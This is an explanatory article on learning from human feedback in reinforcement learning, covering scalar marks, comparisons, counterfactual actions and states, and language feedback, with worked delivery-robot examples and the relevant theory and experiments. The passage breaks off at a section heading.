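# Counterfactual and Rich Human Feedback for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents

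## Rewards, human feedback and counterfactuals: the background

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and in the textbook case a programmer writes the rule that produces it. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule well, so researchers have let people judge the agent's behaviour instead. The simplest judgement is scalar feedback, which is a single number or a mark of good or bad. Rich feedback contains more than a score, such as a correction, a reason or a written critique. Counterfactual feedback is rich feedback in which the trainer (the person who gives the feedback, or a program standing in for one) judges something that did not happen, such as the action the agent should have taken.

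### A robot and a wet floor

A delivery robot carrying a tray of coffee stands at a junction in an office building. It can take a short corridor straight ahead, which somebody has just mopped, or a longer, dry route to the right. It goes straight ahead.

The standard vocabulary, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in full, describes this as follows. The state *s* is the situation in which the robot chooses, including where it is and whether the floor is wet. The action *a* is what it does there. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action the environment moves to a new state and the robot receives a reward *r*. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

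$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The learner's aim is a policy with the highest expected return.

The remaining terms are easier to explain with some invented numbers. The agent loses 1 point for each stretch of corridor, earns 10 for a delivery, and loses 20 for a slip, which also ends the run. The short route has two stretches and, when wet, a 30% chance of a slip on the last one. The longer route has five stretches and no risk of a slip. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

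The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. Going straight has a Q-value of −2 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = −1, and going right has a Q-value of −5 + 10 = 5. The value of the state, V(s), is the average of those Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. If the robot goes straight four times in five, V is 0.2. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so going straight has an advantage of −1.2 and going right has an advantage of +4.8. The advantage depends on the robot's current policy. Once the robot always turns right, V rises to 5 and the advantage of turning right falls to zero, although its Q-value is still 5. On a dry floor, going straight is the better action, because its Q-value is 8 and that of going right is still 5.

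All of this presupposes that somebody wrote the 20-point penalty into the reward. A designer who thought only of speed and deliveries would have left it out. Going straight would then be worth −2 + 0.7 × 10 = 5, exactly as much as going right, and the robot would have no reason to avoid the wet floor. Kaufmann and colleagues give this kind of gap between the written reward and the real goal as a main reason for using human feedback at all. A person watching the robot doesn't need the rule. They could say any of these:

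- "Bad."
- "Bad, you should have gone right."
- "That would be fine if the floor were dry."
- "The wet floor is what matters."

"Bad" is scalar feedback. "You should have gone right" supplies a counterfactual action, one that would have been right in the state the robot was in. "Fine if the floor were dry" supplies a counterfactual state, one in which the robot's action would have been right. The remark about what matters describes a feature of the situation, so it applies to every wet floor, not only to this run. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, sort feedback by whether the person means to evaluate, instruct or describe. Real remarks often do more than one of these. For example, "Bad, you should have gone right" both evaluates and instructs.

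### Learning from marks and comparisons

For a long time, research on training agents from human judgement dealt mostly with the simplest kind of feedback. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) built TAMER, in which a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback. Each time the trainer gives feedback, the agent adjusts Ĥ slightly to reduce the prediction error. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. When the trainer gives no feedback, the agent does not update Ĥ, because the trainer may only have looked away.

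Unusually, the agent never adds up future marks. An ordinary reinforcement learner has to work out which of many earlier actions caused a late penalty. Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already done that work, so a trainer who says "bad" at the junction is accounting for the danger of slipping, whether or not the robot slips this time. If so, a mark is closer to a Q-value than to a reward. The marks also make the agent explore with almost no extra machinery, because each "bad" lowers the prediction for going straight until the prediction for going right is higher, and the robot then goes right. This is quick with two actions, but with many the trainer may have to mark down one wrong action after another.

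Lay users trained TAMER agents in two test domains, and the agents reached a good policy sooner than programs that learned on their own. Knox and Stone asked people only for scores because a trainer sometimes knows that the agent did badly but can't determine why, which makes advice much harder to give than a score. The same objection applies to every richer kind of feedback.

TAMER assumes that a mark depends only on the state and the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online piecework. The participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain cells, and marked each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The experimenters first told them that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them what that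 looked like. The dog followed a script. It behaved as described for two rounds, and in the third every dog took the same safe but roundabout path. The first step of the third round earned a mean mark of +9.8 in the bad-dog group, −18.3 in the alright-dog group and −10.8 in the good-dog group. So people praised or blamed the same step in the same place depending on what the dog had done before. This is hard to reconcile with TAMER's assumption, although it is only one step in one scripted game, the marks varied a lot within each group, and the alright and good groups did not differ reliably.

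Their own algorithm, COACH, reads the mark as an advantage: how much better or worse was this than what the agent usually does? It uses the mark *f* to change the policy directly,

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and α for the size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. In the robot example, a trainer whose marks tracked the advantage would praise the right turn warmly while it was rare and then let the praise fade to nothing. COACH handles that well, since a mark of zero changes nothing. A TAMER agent that received the shrinking marks would lower its estimate of the right turn, and MacGlashan and colleagues report a case on a physical robot in which such fading praise led to unlearning. They trained five behaviours on that robot with COACH. The proof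 that COACH settles on a locally best policy needs marks that really follow the Q-value or the advantage, however, and a trainer can only guess at the agent's policy by watching it.

Someone has to keep watching in both methods. Also in 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, removed that burden by asking for comparisons. A person sees two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. From these answers the system learns a reward model, a function that predicts how the trainer would score behaviour, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the predicted reward. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If R̂₁ and R̂₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, the probability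 that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat R_2 - \hat R_1}}$$

If two clips have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of six raises it to 99.8%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people err at some constant rate even when the better clip is obvious.

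Their experiments used both people and a simulated trainer, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the simulated trainer's, depending on the task. On one task people did better than the program, apparently because they had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. On the Atari game Qbert, 5,500 human comparisons did not get the agent past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Paid contractors gave most of the answers, but one of the researchers gave them on two robotics tasks. Each robotics result with human feedback comes from a single run. The most persuasive demonstration may be a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, for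 which no reward function existed. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

Comparisons became the usual form of human feedback for language models. Developers now combine human feedback with judgements by other AI models and rewards that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes these two additions among three extensions. Lambert, in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, but does not break it down by who or what expressed the preferences. Lambert also notes that when annotators grade how strongly they prefer an answer,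 developers often reduce the grade to better or worse before training, and that written feedback has had much less attention.

### What makes feedback counterfactual

A counterfactual has a fact, an alternative and a contrast between the two. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) uses a template from earlier work on explanation: if a different event had happened, the outcome would have been different too. In the feedback "bad, you should have gone right", the fact is that the robot went straight ahead on a wet floor and earned a bad mark. The alternative is that it turns right at the same junction and earns a good one. The contrast is the claim that changing only the action changes the mark.

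The contrast is easy to overlook because the other two parts already look like data. Suppose a trainer says "bad" on Monday when the robot goes straight and "good" on Tuesday when it happens to turn right. The robot has the same two marks, but no information that they belong together or that the turn, rather than the day, made the difference.

Karalus and Lindner write negative feedback with a counterfactual action as (−1, ⟨+1, s, a_cf⟩), where a_cf is the action the trainer would have preferred in state *s*. They write negative feedback with a counterfactual state as (−1, ⟨+1, s_cf, a⟩), where s_cf is a state in which action *a* would have been right. They feed both kinds into TAMER as extra training signals. Both are upward counterfactuals, which describe a better alternative to what happened. A downward counterfactual describes a worse one, as in "At least you didn't take the stairs."

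Counterfactual feedback resembles several other kinds of feedback. It comes after the action, unlike advice, which comes before. A demonstration is an example of good behaviour that doesn't refer to anything the agent did. A correction improves on what the agent has just done, so it can overlap with counterfactual feedback, as in "you should have gone right", which corrects a single step. Metz and colleagues distinguish more broadly between feedback on behaviour the person has observed and feedback on hypothetical behaviour. In their example, a household robot carries a wet mop across a carpet. "You made the carpet wet" is about the observed behaviour, and "you should walk around it" is about hypothetical behaviour. Their hypothetical class is wider than counterfactual feedback because it also includes demonstrations and general rules. The distinction matters for learning because hypothetical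 behaviour, unlike observed behaviour, need not come from the agent's own policy. As long as the delivery robot keeps going straight, ratings of its runs cover only the short corridor, while one counterfactual remark covers the way round before the robot has tried it.

The word has two other uses in the same literature, and they are easy to confuse with this one. In work on explaining AI systems, the agent shows the counterfactual to the person. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an answer to the question of how an input would have to change for a system to decide differently. Their example is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change in the application. The delivery robot might display that it would have turned right had its floor sensor given a higher reading. That tells the trainer something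 about the policy, including its mistakes, and nothing yet about what the policy ought to be. (Showing trainers such displays can be a way of getting better feedback out of them.)

In other work, a causal model computes the counterfactual without human input. Karalus and Lindner cite Lu and colleagues, who used structural causal models (sets of equations for how each quantity depends on the others) to reduce the amount of data reinforcement learning needs. For the delivery robot, such a model could take a recorded slip and calculate what would have happened if the robot had turned right. The model predicts an outcome and can be wrong about how floors and wheels behave. A trainer who gives a counterfactual is judging what the robot should have done, and this goes wrong when the trainer misjudges the situation or can't say what they want. Here, "counterfactual feedback" means only the trainer's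 kind.

### Two meanings of "alternative to scalar rewards"

Papers on rich feedback often present it as an alternative to scalar rewards. This can mean that the person gives, or that the learner optimises, something other than a number. Most methods change only what the person gives.

In Christiano and colleagues' system, trainers never state a score, but their choices are used to build a reward model that outputs one number per step, and the agent maximises the sum. Metz and colleagues' general account also includes a translation step, which must turn any feedback into a target (the piece of behaviour or the feature the feedback is about) and a real number for it. For a spoken comment, their simple example is a program that classes the sentence as negative, neutral or positive and outputs −1, 0 or +1. That program might well class "that would be fine if the floor were dry" as positive.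 A better translation would distinguish the wet floor from the dry one, but it would still have to give each a number.

Some methods go further. Karalus and Lindner mention policy shaping, which treats feedback as a label on what the policy should do rather than as a reward. Kaufmann and colleagues note that fitting a policy to human feedback without a separate reward model was rare for a long time and has recently come back, mainly for language models. COACH falls between the two meanings because it learns no reward function but still needs a number from the trainer.

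Richer feedback from the trainer can help a robot learn sooner that wet floors are dangerous. But if that feedback becomes one more term in a learned reward, the robot will still maximise the reward where it is wrong, for example on a floor that is icy but not wet.

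## How much one piece of feedback tells the agent

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction with four exits and doesn't know which one is right. It takes an exit and the trainer says "bad", which leaves three possibilities. If the trainer had instead said "you should have taken the second exit", only one would be left. Information theory measures this reduction in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. "Bad" gives the robot log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, while naming the right exit gives it log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

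"Good" is also worth 2 bits because it identifies the right action, but a robot that chooses at random receives it only one time in four, so a mark is worth 0.81 bits on average. The gap between "bad" and naming the right action grows with the number of options. With 1,000 possible actions, "bad" is worth about 0.001 bits and naming the right action about 10. A counterfactual state adds information about a second situation. "Wrong here, but right on a dry floor" gives 0.42 bits about the wet junction and another 2 bits about the dry one, if the robot had no information about it before.

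These figures assume that the trainer never makes mistakes. If the trainer names the right exit 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, the feedback provides 1.37 bits instead of 2. The figures also treat each junction separately, so solving one doesn't help the robot with the next. To learn something it can use at other junctions, the robot has to treat feedback as evidence about the reward, which represents what the trainer cares about.

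### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way to do this for many kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice. The trainer could have said or done various things, and probably picked this one because it leads to better behaviour than the others. The options form the choice set *C*. A grounding function ψ turns each option into robot behaviour, because a sentence or a push has no reward of its own. If *w* stands for the weights in the reward, the probability that the trainer picks option *c* is

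$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r_w(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r_w(\psi(c'))}}$$

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the trainer picks the best option. At β = 0 the trainer chooses at random, and when β is large the trainer almost always picks the best option. With two clips and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average, where a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

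In an invented example, the robot's reward for a route is w₁ × speed + w₂ × dryness. Route A scores 3 for speed and 0 for dryness, so it is worth 3w₁. Route B scores 1 and 2, so it is worth w₁ + 2w₂. If the trainer says "B is better" and is never wrong, then w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 3w₁, which simplifies to w₂ ≥ w₁. From this feedback, the robot learns that dryness has at least as much weight as speed.

Real trainers sometimes choose the option they value less. Take a trainer with w = (0.2, 0.8), for whom A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 1.8. With β = 1, this trainer prefers B with probability 0.77. Suppose the robot initially assigns 50% probability to these weights and 50% to the reverse, (0.8, 0.2). One answer of "B is better" raises the probability of the first set to 77%, a gain of only 0.22 bits. A second, independent answer of "B is better" raises it to 92%. With β = 5, a single answer would have raised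 it above 99%.

Demonstrations and corrections also become constraints, usually more of them at once. Suppose the example has a third route, C, that scores 2 for speed and 1.5 for dryness. The weights are scaled to sum to 1, and w₂ can initially lie anywhere between 0 and 1. We again assume that the trainer never errs.

- **Comparison.** "B is better than A" leaves w₂ between 0.5 and 1. That is worth 1 bit.
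- **Demonstration.** The trainer drives the robot along C, having all three routes to choose from. C must then be at least as good as both A and B, which leaves w₂ between 0.4 and 0.67. That is worth 1.9 bits.
- **Correction.** The robot sets off along A and the trainer steers it onto C. If the robot concludes only that C beats A, w₂ lies between 0.4 and 1, which is worth 0.74 bits. If it assumes the trainer could as easily have steered it onto B, the correction is worth as much as the demonstration.

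So the same push is worth 0.74 bits or 1.9, depending on what the robot assumes the trainer turned down. Jeon and colleagues give the choice set and grounding for many kinds of feedback, including these:

| Feedback | What the trainer could have chosen | Behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two runs | The chosen run |
| Demonstration | Any possible run | The run shown |
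| Correction by hand | Any push on the robot | The robot's own path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Good or bad mark | Either mark | For "good", what the robot did; for "bad", what the trainer expected |
| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping at that point, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Any instruction the robot handles | Every run that fits the instruction, all equally likely |

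The entry for marks is consistent with the finding of MacGlashan and colleagues that people judge a step against what the agent usually does. On this reading, even a trainer who only says "bad" is comparing the run with a counterfactual one, without saying which. A trainer who gives a counterfactual action specifies the alternative. For this kind of feedback, the options are the actions the trainer might have named, and the grounding replaces the agent's action with the named one.

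The options a trainer can choose from also affect what a piece of feedback leaves open. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid with a rug, where the reward has weights for walking on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. A comparison of two routes that both reach the goal rules out rewards under which walking on the rug is good, but leaves the weight on the goal open. A demonstration settles the weight on the goal as well, because the trainer could have shown a route that stopped short. Similarly, a robot that stands still obeys the instruction "do not go into the water", but a trainer who wanted it to stand still would presumably have said so.

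Every kind of feedback yields a probability, so the robot can combine several kinds by multiplying the probabilities. It can also estimate which kind would be most informative to ask for next, and the most informative kind changes as feedback accumulates.

### Learning from language without seeing the reward

A few weights can't express most of what people say. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weights with a hypothesis η, a text that describes the task fully enough to determine each action's reward and the feedback it would receive. In each round the agent acts and receives feedback in words, but never sees the reward.

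The agent tests each hypothesis η with a verifier loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, which is zero if η is consistent with feedback *o* on action *a*. Suppose the robot has gone down a wet, narrow corridor and is considering two hypotheses, "wet floors are dangerous" and "narrow corridors are dangerous". The feedback "Bad" is consistent with both, but "That would be fine if the floor were dry" is consistent only with the first, so the second gets a positive loss. A hypothesis with a low loss may still be false, because a low loss means only that the feedback so far has not contradicted it.

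How many rounds the agent needs depends on how fast the feedback removes hypotheses that disagree about reward. Xu and colleagues measure this with what they call the transfer eluder dimension. Suppose η′ is true and the agent is considering η. The excess loss of η on a past action aᵢ is

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i, o, \eta)\big] - \min_{\eta''} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i, o, \eta'')\big]$$

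where f is the distribution of feedback under η′. If these excesses add up to no more than ε², the feedback so far has not really separated the two hypotheses. A new action is independent of the past ones if some such pair still disagrees about its reward by more than ε. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each is independent of those before it, for ε or some larger threshold. Roughly, it counts how often an action's reward can still surprise the agent. The older eluder dimension, due to Russo and Van Roy, does the same for an agent that sees rewards.

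The main example is a hidden solution of *L* steps with *S* options for each. The agent proposes a whole solution and receives a reward of 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise.

| Feedback on each attempt | Order of the dimension | With S = 10 and L = 5, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S·L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
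| The whole solution | constant | 1 |

With only the reward, each failure rules out one of 100,000 possible solutions. If the agent also learns the position of its first error, it can solve the steps one at a time, in about ten tries each. A correction gives the agent one correct step per attempt. A demonstration gives it the complete solution, which contains 16.6 bits, all at once.

Most of the drop in attempts comes between the top two rows, and feedback doesn't need to be in language to achieve it. If the score were the number of right steps, the agent could change one step at a time and see whether the score rose or fell, which would take at most about 50 attempts. The figure of 100,000 is therefore so high largely because an all-or-nothing reward gives the agent so little information. Corrections still reduce the number of attempts another tenfold here, because the agent no longer has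 to search among the ten options.

Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from discriminative feedback is never harder than learning from the reward alone, as measured by the two dimensions, and can be much easier. Feedback is discriminative if, whenever two hypotheses imply different rewards, the verifier can distinguish them at least in proportion to that difference.

### HELiX

HELiX, the algorithm Xu and colleagues built on this theory, keeps every hypothesis whose average loss is close to the lowest so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes that action. Otherwise, it acts on the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward, so that the agent either does well or learns that the prediction was wrong.

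Their guarantee concerns regret, the total reward the agent loses by not choosing the best action from the start. After *T* rounds it is at most of order

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where *d* is the transfer eluder dimension and *N* measures how many really different hypotheses there are. By this bound, halving the average loss per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If the loss is a squared error, the bound grows with √T and four times as many are enough. Since *d* sits under a square root, reducing it from 100,000 to 5 shrinks that factor about 141-fold.

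The dimension *d* can also overstate how hard a task is. If the feedback always names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, *d* can be infinite even though the task is trivial. HELiX still works in this case because all its remaining hypotheses have the same best action. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that *d* is not a lower bound on difficulty, and finding one remains an open problem.

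The experiments used Battleship, where a player has to find hidden ships, and Minesweeper, where a player uncovers squares while avoiding mines. The player was Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, a language model from 2024, and the game software gave the feedback. In Battleship, for instance, the software reported a hit or miss, the length of the ship and an updated map. In the practical version of HELiX, the model proposes three hypotheses and an action for each, then scores every action under every hypothesis. HELiX collected more reward than a baseline in which the model wrote one hypothesis and acted on it, but it used 4.0 times as many tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper. All the agents in a game received the same kind of feedback, so the results are evidence for keeping several hypotheses open, but they don't test the more interesting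 part of the theory, which is whether richer feedback beats poorer feedback.

### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee holds only if the agent can interpret the feedback, the feedback has no systematic error, and the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers. All three conditions are doubtful when the trainers are human.

Xu and colleagues find that if the verifier gives the true hypothesis an average loss that is too high by Δ, the regret bound gains a term of order √Δ in every round. With Δ = 0.01, that is about a tenth of the maximum reward per round, up to constants, and more feedback doesn't remove it. An error of up to δ in working out rewards from a hypothesis also adds at most 2δ per round.

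When feedback is a choice, the robot has to guess which options the trainer was choosing among. The earlier trainer with w = (0.2, 0.8) would like route B best but doesn't know it exists. When the robot sets off along A, the trainer steers it onto C. If the robot assumes the trainer rejected B, it concludes that w₂ is at most 0.67, when the true value is 0.8. The cautious reading, that the trainer prefers C to A, gives only 0.74 bits but would have been correct.

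Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes they saw both infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more. To measure the effect of such errors, Freedman and colleagues had a simulated trainer give demonstrations on small grids containing lava, and compared the resulting behaviour with that of a robot that knew the true choice set, meaning the options the trainer actually had. The median loss was zero for every type of error. The mean loss was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the trainer's options plus a better one, as in the corridor example. It rose to 2.06 when the robot's set contained a better option but also lacked some of the trainer's real ones. In the worst of these cases, the trainer picked the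 lesser of two bad routes, and the robot assumed that only better ones had been available and inferred that the trainer liked lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes this reversal less likely, although too large a set can still mislead the robot, as it does in the corridor.

The kind of feedback a person chooses can also mislead the robot. If a person switches the robot off when they could have corrected it, the robot might infer that no available correction was good enough. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, making such inferences helped the robot learn more when the simulated trainer chose the kind of feedback sensibly. When the trainer chose at random but the robot assumed the choice was sensible, the robot's beliefs became badly distorted.

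Repeated feedback makes up for the information lost to random mistakes, but it doesn't correct systematic ones. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how wrong the learned reward can be when the robot's model of the person is slightly wrong. For continuous actions, the paper constructs a worst case in which a person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, yet their demonstrations lead to a hugely wrong reward. This case is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the data. But the paper also proves that if the person's choices respond smoothly to the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most a constant times the error in the model. Its experiments, on grids and a lunar-landing game with simulated biases and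 some real human demonstrations, agree with this second result.

Whether a robot knows a person's biases seems to matter more than whether the person is biased. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know how a simulated person deviates from rational choice with robots that always assume the formula above. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than the irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that the two rewards are about equally good.

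Feedback can mislead a robot when none of the hypotheses it considers is true. Suppose the trainer prefers route B because route A passes a room where people are on the phone. The robot has weights only for speed and dryness, so it concludes that dryness matters, and on a day when both routes are dry it takes A. More comparisons between the same routes make it more confident in that conclusion. Even if the trainer's choices look contradictory, a low β lets the robot attribute them to carelessness. The trainer could name the missing feature by saying "The noise is the problem", but a robot with only those two weights cannot represent it. A hypothesis written as text could. The bit count doesn't include this advantage of the approach of Xu and colleagues.

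In ten Battleship games checked by hand, the model's candidates included the true hypothesis at about 96% of steps. Battleship has fixed rules and one unknown, the position of the ships. Listing what a person might want from a delivery robot is much harder.

### Why the exponential gap is no general law

Related theory gives reason to doubt that detailed feedback is exponentially better than a single score, even though the hidden-steps example suggests it is. The theory compares process supervision, which scores every step, with outcome supervision, which gives one score for the whole run. Both use scalar feedback, so the theory doesn't cover corrections or reasons, but it does address how much a learner loses when it receives only a score for the whole run.

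Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study learning from a fixed set of recorded runs. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, fills them in, and then trains as if someone had scored each step. For any policy, the error in its estimated return is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of runs, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. *C* is the coverage: the largest factor by which the policy visits some state and action more often than the recorded runs do. What matters is that *C* concerns single steps, not whole runs. With five independent steps, ten options each and random data, any given option turns up in one run in ten, so *C* is 10, although any complete sequence turns up only once in 100,000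 runs. Under good coverage, then, outcome supervision costs at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) puts the price at a single extra factor of *H*. That is not exponential, but for a task of a thousand steps it could still mean a thousand times as much data.

The hidden-steps example is an exception to this result because its steps aren't independent. The last step earns a reward only if the first four are right, and only one in 100,000 random attempts gets all five right. *C* is therefore also 100,000, so the guarantee is of little use. Detailed feedback thus has its large advantage in tasks where the agent hardly ever succeeds by itself and the score doesn't show how close it came.

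Learning from outcome scores is harder when the agent has to collect its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcome scores alone, provided that some fixed dataset could cover everything the agent's policies might do. They also construct a two-step task, with a reward that depends on *d* parameters, where learning from outcome scores requires a number of runs exponential in *d*. With a score for each step, about d²/ε² runs are enough to come within ε of the best policy. The length of a task therefore doesn't determine whether the gap between the two kinds of feedback is exponential.

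## Telling the agent what it should have done instead

A trainer whose agent keeps failing can tell it what it should have done. Karalus and Lindner added this option to TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict the trainer's ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Their paper dates from 2021, and they revised it for a conference in 2022.

### A mark with a counterfactual attached

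After giving a mark *h* to the agent's action *a* in state *s*, the trainer can add a triple ⟨h_cf, s_cf, a_cf⟩, containing a second mark and the state and action it applies to. This partly answers Knox and Stone's objection to richer feedback, because a trainer who can't say why the agent did badly can leave the triple out.

Training runs as in plain TAMER unless the trainer adds a triple. The agent then adjusts its predictions to reduce a loss with three parts. Leaving out any weights on the parts, the loss is

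$$L = \big(\hat H(s,a) - h\big)^2 + \big(\hat H(s_{cf},a_{cf}) - h_{cf}\big)^2 + \cos(z, z_{cf})$$

The first part is the ordinary TAMER update, and the second applies the same update to the counterfactual pair. In the third, z and z_cf are the vectors that represent the two pairs inside the neural network. Their cosine similarity ranges from 1 when they point in the same direction to −1 when they point in opposite directions, so reducing it pushes the representations apart.

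Suppose the delivery robot's junction has a third exit, on the left, which leads to a staircase. The robot goes straight ahead across the wet floor, and the trainer says "bad, you should have gone right". This feedback gives h = −1 and the triple ⟨+1, wet junction, right⟩. Suppose also that each update moves a prediction a quarter of the way towards the mark.

| Predicted mark at the wet junction | Straight | Left | Right |
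|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feedback | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After "bad" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After "bad, you should have gone right" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.325 |

If the robot is told only "bad", it tries the stairs next and turns right on its third attempt, but with the counterfactual it turns right on its second attempt.

The table assumes that the robot stores a separate prediction for each action, which a neural network doesn't. Suppose the network represents going straight at the wet junction as (0.8, 0.6) and turning right there as (0.6, 0.8), and its prediction is a weighted sum of the two numbers. The cosine similarity is 0.96, so almost everything the network learns about one action carries over to the other. The −1 lowers the prediction for going straight by 0.35 and the prediction for turning right by 0.34, while the +1 raises the prediction for turning right by only 0.23.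 Turning right ends up at −0.01 and going straight at 0.27, so the robot still wrongly ranks going straight above turning right. If the cosine similarity were zero, the two updates wouldn't interfere and the numbers in the table would be correct.

### Why a better alternative should help more than a worse one

The triple can also hold a downward counterfactual, such as "at least you didn't take the stairs", with a mark of −1 for the stairs. Karalus and Lindner's argument for upward counterfactuals uses the performance difference lemma, a standard result about how much better one policy is than another. If J is a policy's expected return, then

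$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

To find how much a new policy π′ changes the expected return, we run it and add up the advantages of its actions under the old policy π. In the original example with two exits, turning right had an advantage of 4.8, so a policy that always turns right raises the expected return by 4.8, from 0.2 to 5.

If the trainer is right, an upward counterfactual identifies an action with a positive advantage, and an agent that switches to such actions is bound to improve. A downward counterfactual identifies an action to avoid but not what to do instead. If the robot never takes the stairs anyway, learning that they are bad doesn't change its return. The lemma doesn't show how many pieces of feedback either kind saves, so Karalus and Lindner ran experiments to find out.

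### Tests with a simulated trainer

They used three standard test environments: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), LunarLander (landing a small spacecraft) and MiniGrid (navigating small grid worlds). A simulated trainer gave all the feedback, and each experiment ran with 25 random seeds. They measured the optimality gap, which is how far an agent's score falls short of a target. In further runs, the trainer gave feedback less often, or about a quarter of its feedback was wrong (a feedback quality of 0.75).

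Counterfactual actions worked better than plain TAMER. Counterfactual states did worse, with problems in some environments and when feedback was noisy. Upward counterfactuals worked better than downward ones, as the lemma suggests.

A mark with a counterfactual gives the learner two training examples instead of one, so it might learn faster just because it has more data. The most useful comparison is therefore with a control in which the trainer supplied correct examples unrelated to what the agent had just done. The control also provides extra data, but both upward and downward counterfactuals worked better than it did, so the connection between the two examples matters. The comparison doesn't show why. The cosine term may help the network distinguish the two cases, or counterfactuals may help simply because they concern situations the agent actually gets into, while unrelated examples may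 concern situations it never meets.

The gains came mainly early in training, as one would expect, because an agent that makes many mistakes gets many corrections. Later there is less to correct, and plain TAMER can catch up. A faster start may still matter a lot to a person who has to sit through the early failures.

Karalus and Lindner wanted to speed up learning because slow learning frustrates human trainers, but a program gave all the feedback in these tests, and nobody measured frustration or mental effort. The tests also compared methods by the amount of feedback given, not the time spent giving it. A program can supply the right action as quickly as it can label an action "bad", but a person may need several times as long to do so, and the advantage per minute could be much smaller or disappear.

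### Why counterfactual states are harder to use

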